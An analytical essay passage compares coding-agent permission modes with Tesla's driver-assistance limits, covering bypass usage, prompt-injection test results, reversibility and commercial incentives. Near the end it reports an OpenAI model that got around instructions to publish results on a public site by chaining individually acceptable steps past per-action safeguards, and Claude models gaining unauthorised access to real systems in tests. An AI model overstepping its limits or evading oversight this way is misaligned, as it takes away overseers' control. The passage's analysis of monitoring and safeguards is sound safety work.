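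Software enforces some of the limits on where people should use auto mode, while others are advice. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to outsiders, and auto mode ignores allow-rules that are too broad. But for high-stakes changes to systems that serve customers, the company only recommends that users review the actions themselves. Tesla similarly used its manual to restrict Autosteer to highways.

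Auto mode has no equivalent of the camera that watches a Tesla driver. Monitoring the user is less necessary with an agent, because an agent can stop and wait for hours without endangering anyone, while a car at 70 mph needs its driver within seconds. But an agent that doesn't stop can do a lot of damage while its user is asleep.

In an essay, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance to AI products. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, connected the essay to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. He worried that nobody would take the danger seriously until such an attack caused economic harm that made headlines.

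Users' settings fit this description quite well. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched on bypass or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass. An uneventful record is also weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the space shuttle, because an attacker, unlike cold weather, can wait until millions of agents have broad permissions and an attack would do the most damage.

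### Who gains from fewer prompts

While an agent waits for a user to answer a prompt, it stops working, and customers who pay by use stop spending. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The later figure is more than eight times the price of an FSD subscription. AI companies therefore gain more directly from long unattended runs than Tesla does from an extra hour on FSD. They have less incentive to encourage such runs when customers pay a flat monthly fee, since heavier use then costs the company money. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, so they save nothing by switching it off.

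Employers also push workers to use AI, a pressure that drivers don't face. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted AI tools.

Rivals offer much the same choices. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode and a full-access mode. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. But even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the difference came from the models rather than auto mode. OpenAI had also released a new version of its review mode shortly before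 Anthropic published the results.

It is a good sign that a company advertises how well its agent resists attack, and not only how long it can work unattended. But customers learn only about what somebody chose to test, as with the ratings of hands-free cars.

### Settings, undo and one update for every task

Drivers could not stop confirming lane changes until Tesla allowed it. Coding agents, by contrast, have let users loosen most permissions themselves, and many did so before Anthropic changed the default. Some of the growth in agents' permissions therefore comes from users. The makers still influence it, because they decide how often agents ask for approval and how easily users can turn those requests off.

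Programmers can also undo much of what an agent does, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. In a sample of almost a million actions from early 2026, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. This is a strong reason to allow agents more freedom than cars, but the percentage applies to single actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a session with 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one.

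*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. Removing the approval prompt for an email to a customer doesn't make the email easier to take back. A company can therefore relax approval for edits to a draft and keep it for emails, payments and deletions. Auto mode is meant to make this distinction.

The share of agents' work that affects the outside world may be growing. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the UK AI Security Institute found that tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months.

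An update to an agent can also affect many kinds of work at once. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Its published evidence was specifically for Claude Code. Programmers have tests, colleagues who review their work and earlier versions to return to, whereas someone using an agent for correspondence may have none of these. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but a low rate of missed commands in coding doesn't establish a low rate elsewhere.

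### Permissions taken back

Companies can also withdraw permissions, and two did so in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and that some of the company's staff were using. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions and published them on a public site.

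OpenAI paused access to the model. Its safeguards checked one action at a time, and the model had sometimes reached a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The company built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session, trained the model to remember instructions better, and wrote new tests based on the failures. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI considered the missed ones minor. It restored limited access and in July, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

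The public post also shows that some actions can't be fully undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a longer series of pauses. In April the company froze changes to its models' training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those tasks for faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work.

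After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the riskier training, with more safeguards. It admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so its staff had the same trouble with frequent warnings as its customers.

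Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Even so, both companies made sacrifices to pause, and neither waited for a regulator to order it. The pauses are good evidence that companies can withdraw despite competition. Anthropic nevertheless called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

These were mostly permissions used inside the companies or in tests, where few customers would notice the loss. In the same month that Anthropic kept some training tasks on hold, it gave Claude Code more freedom on customers' computers. Judging by Anthropic's data, the new default was probably safer than what many customers had been doing, so the two decisions are consistent. But withdrawing auto mode would be much harder, because companies now depend on agents working through the night.
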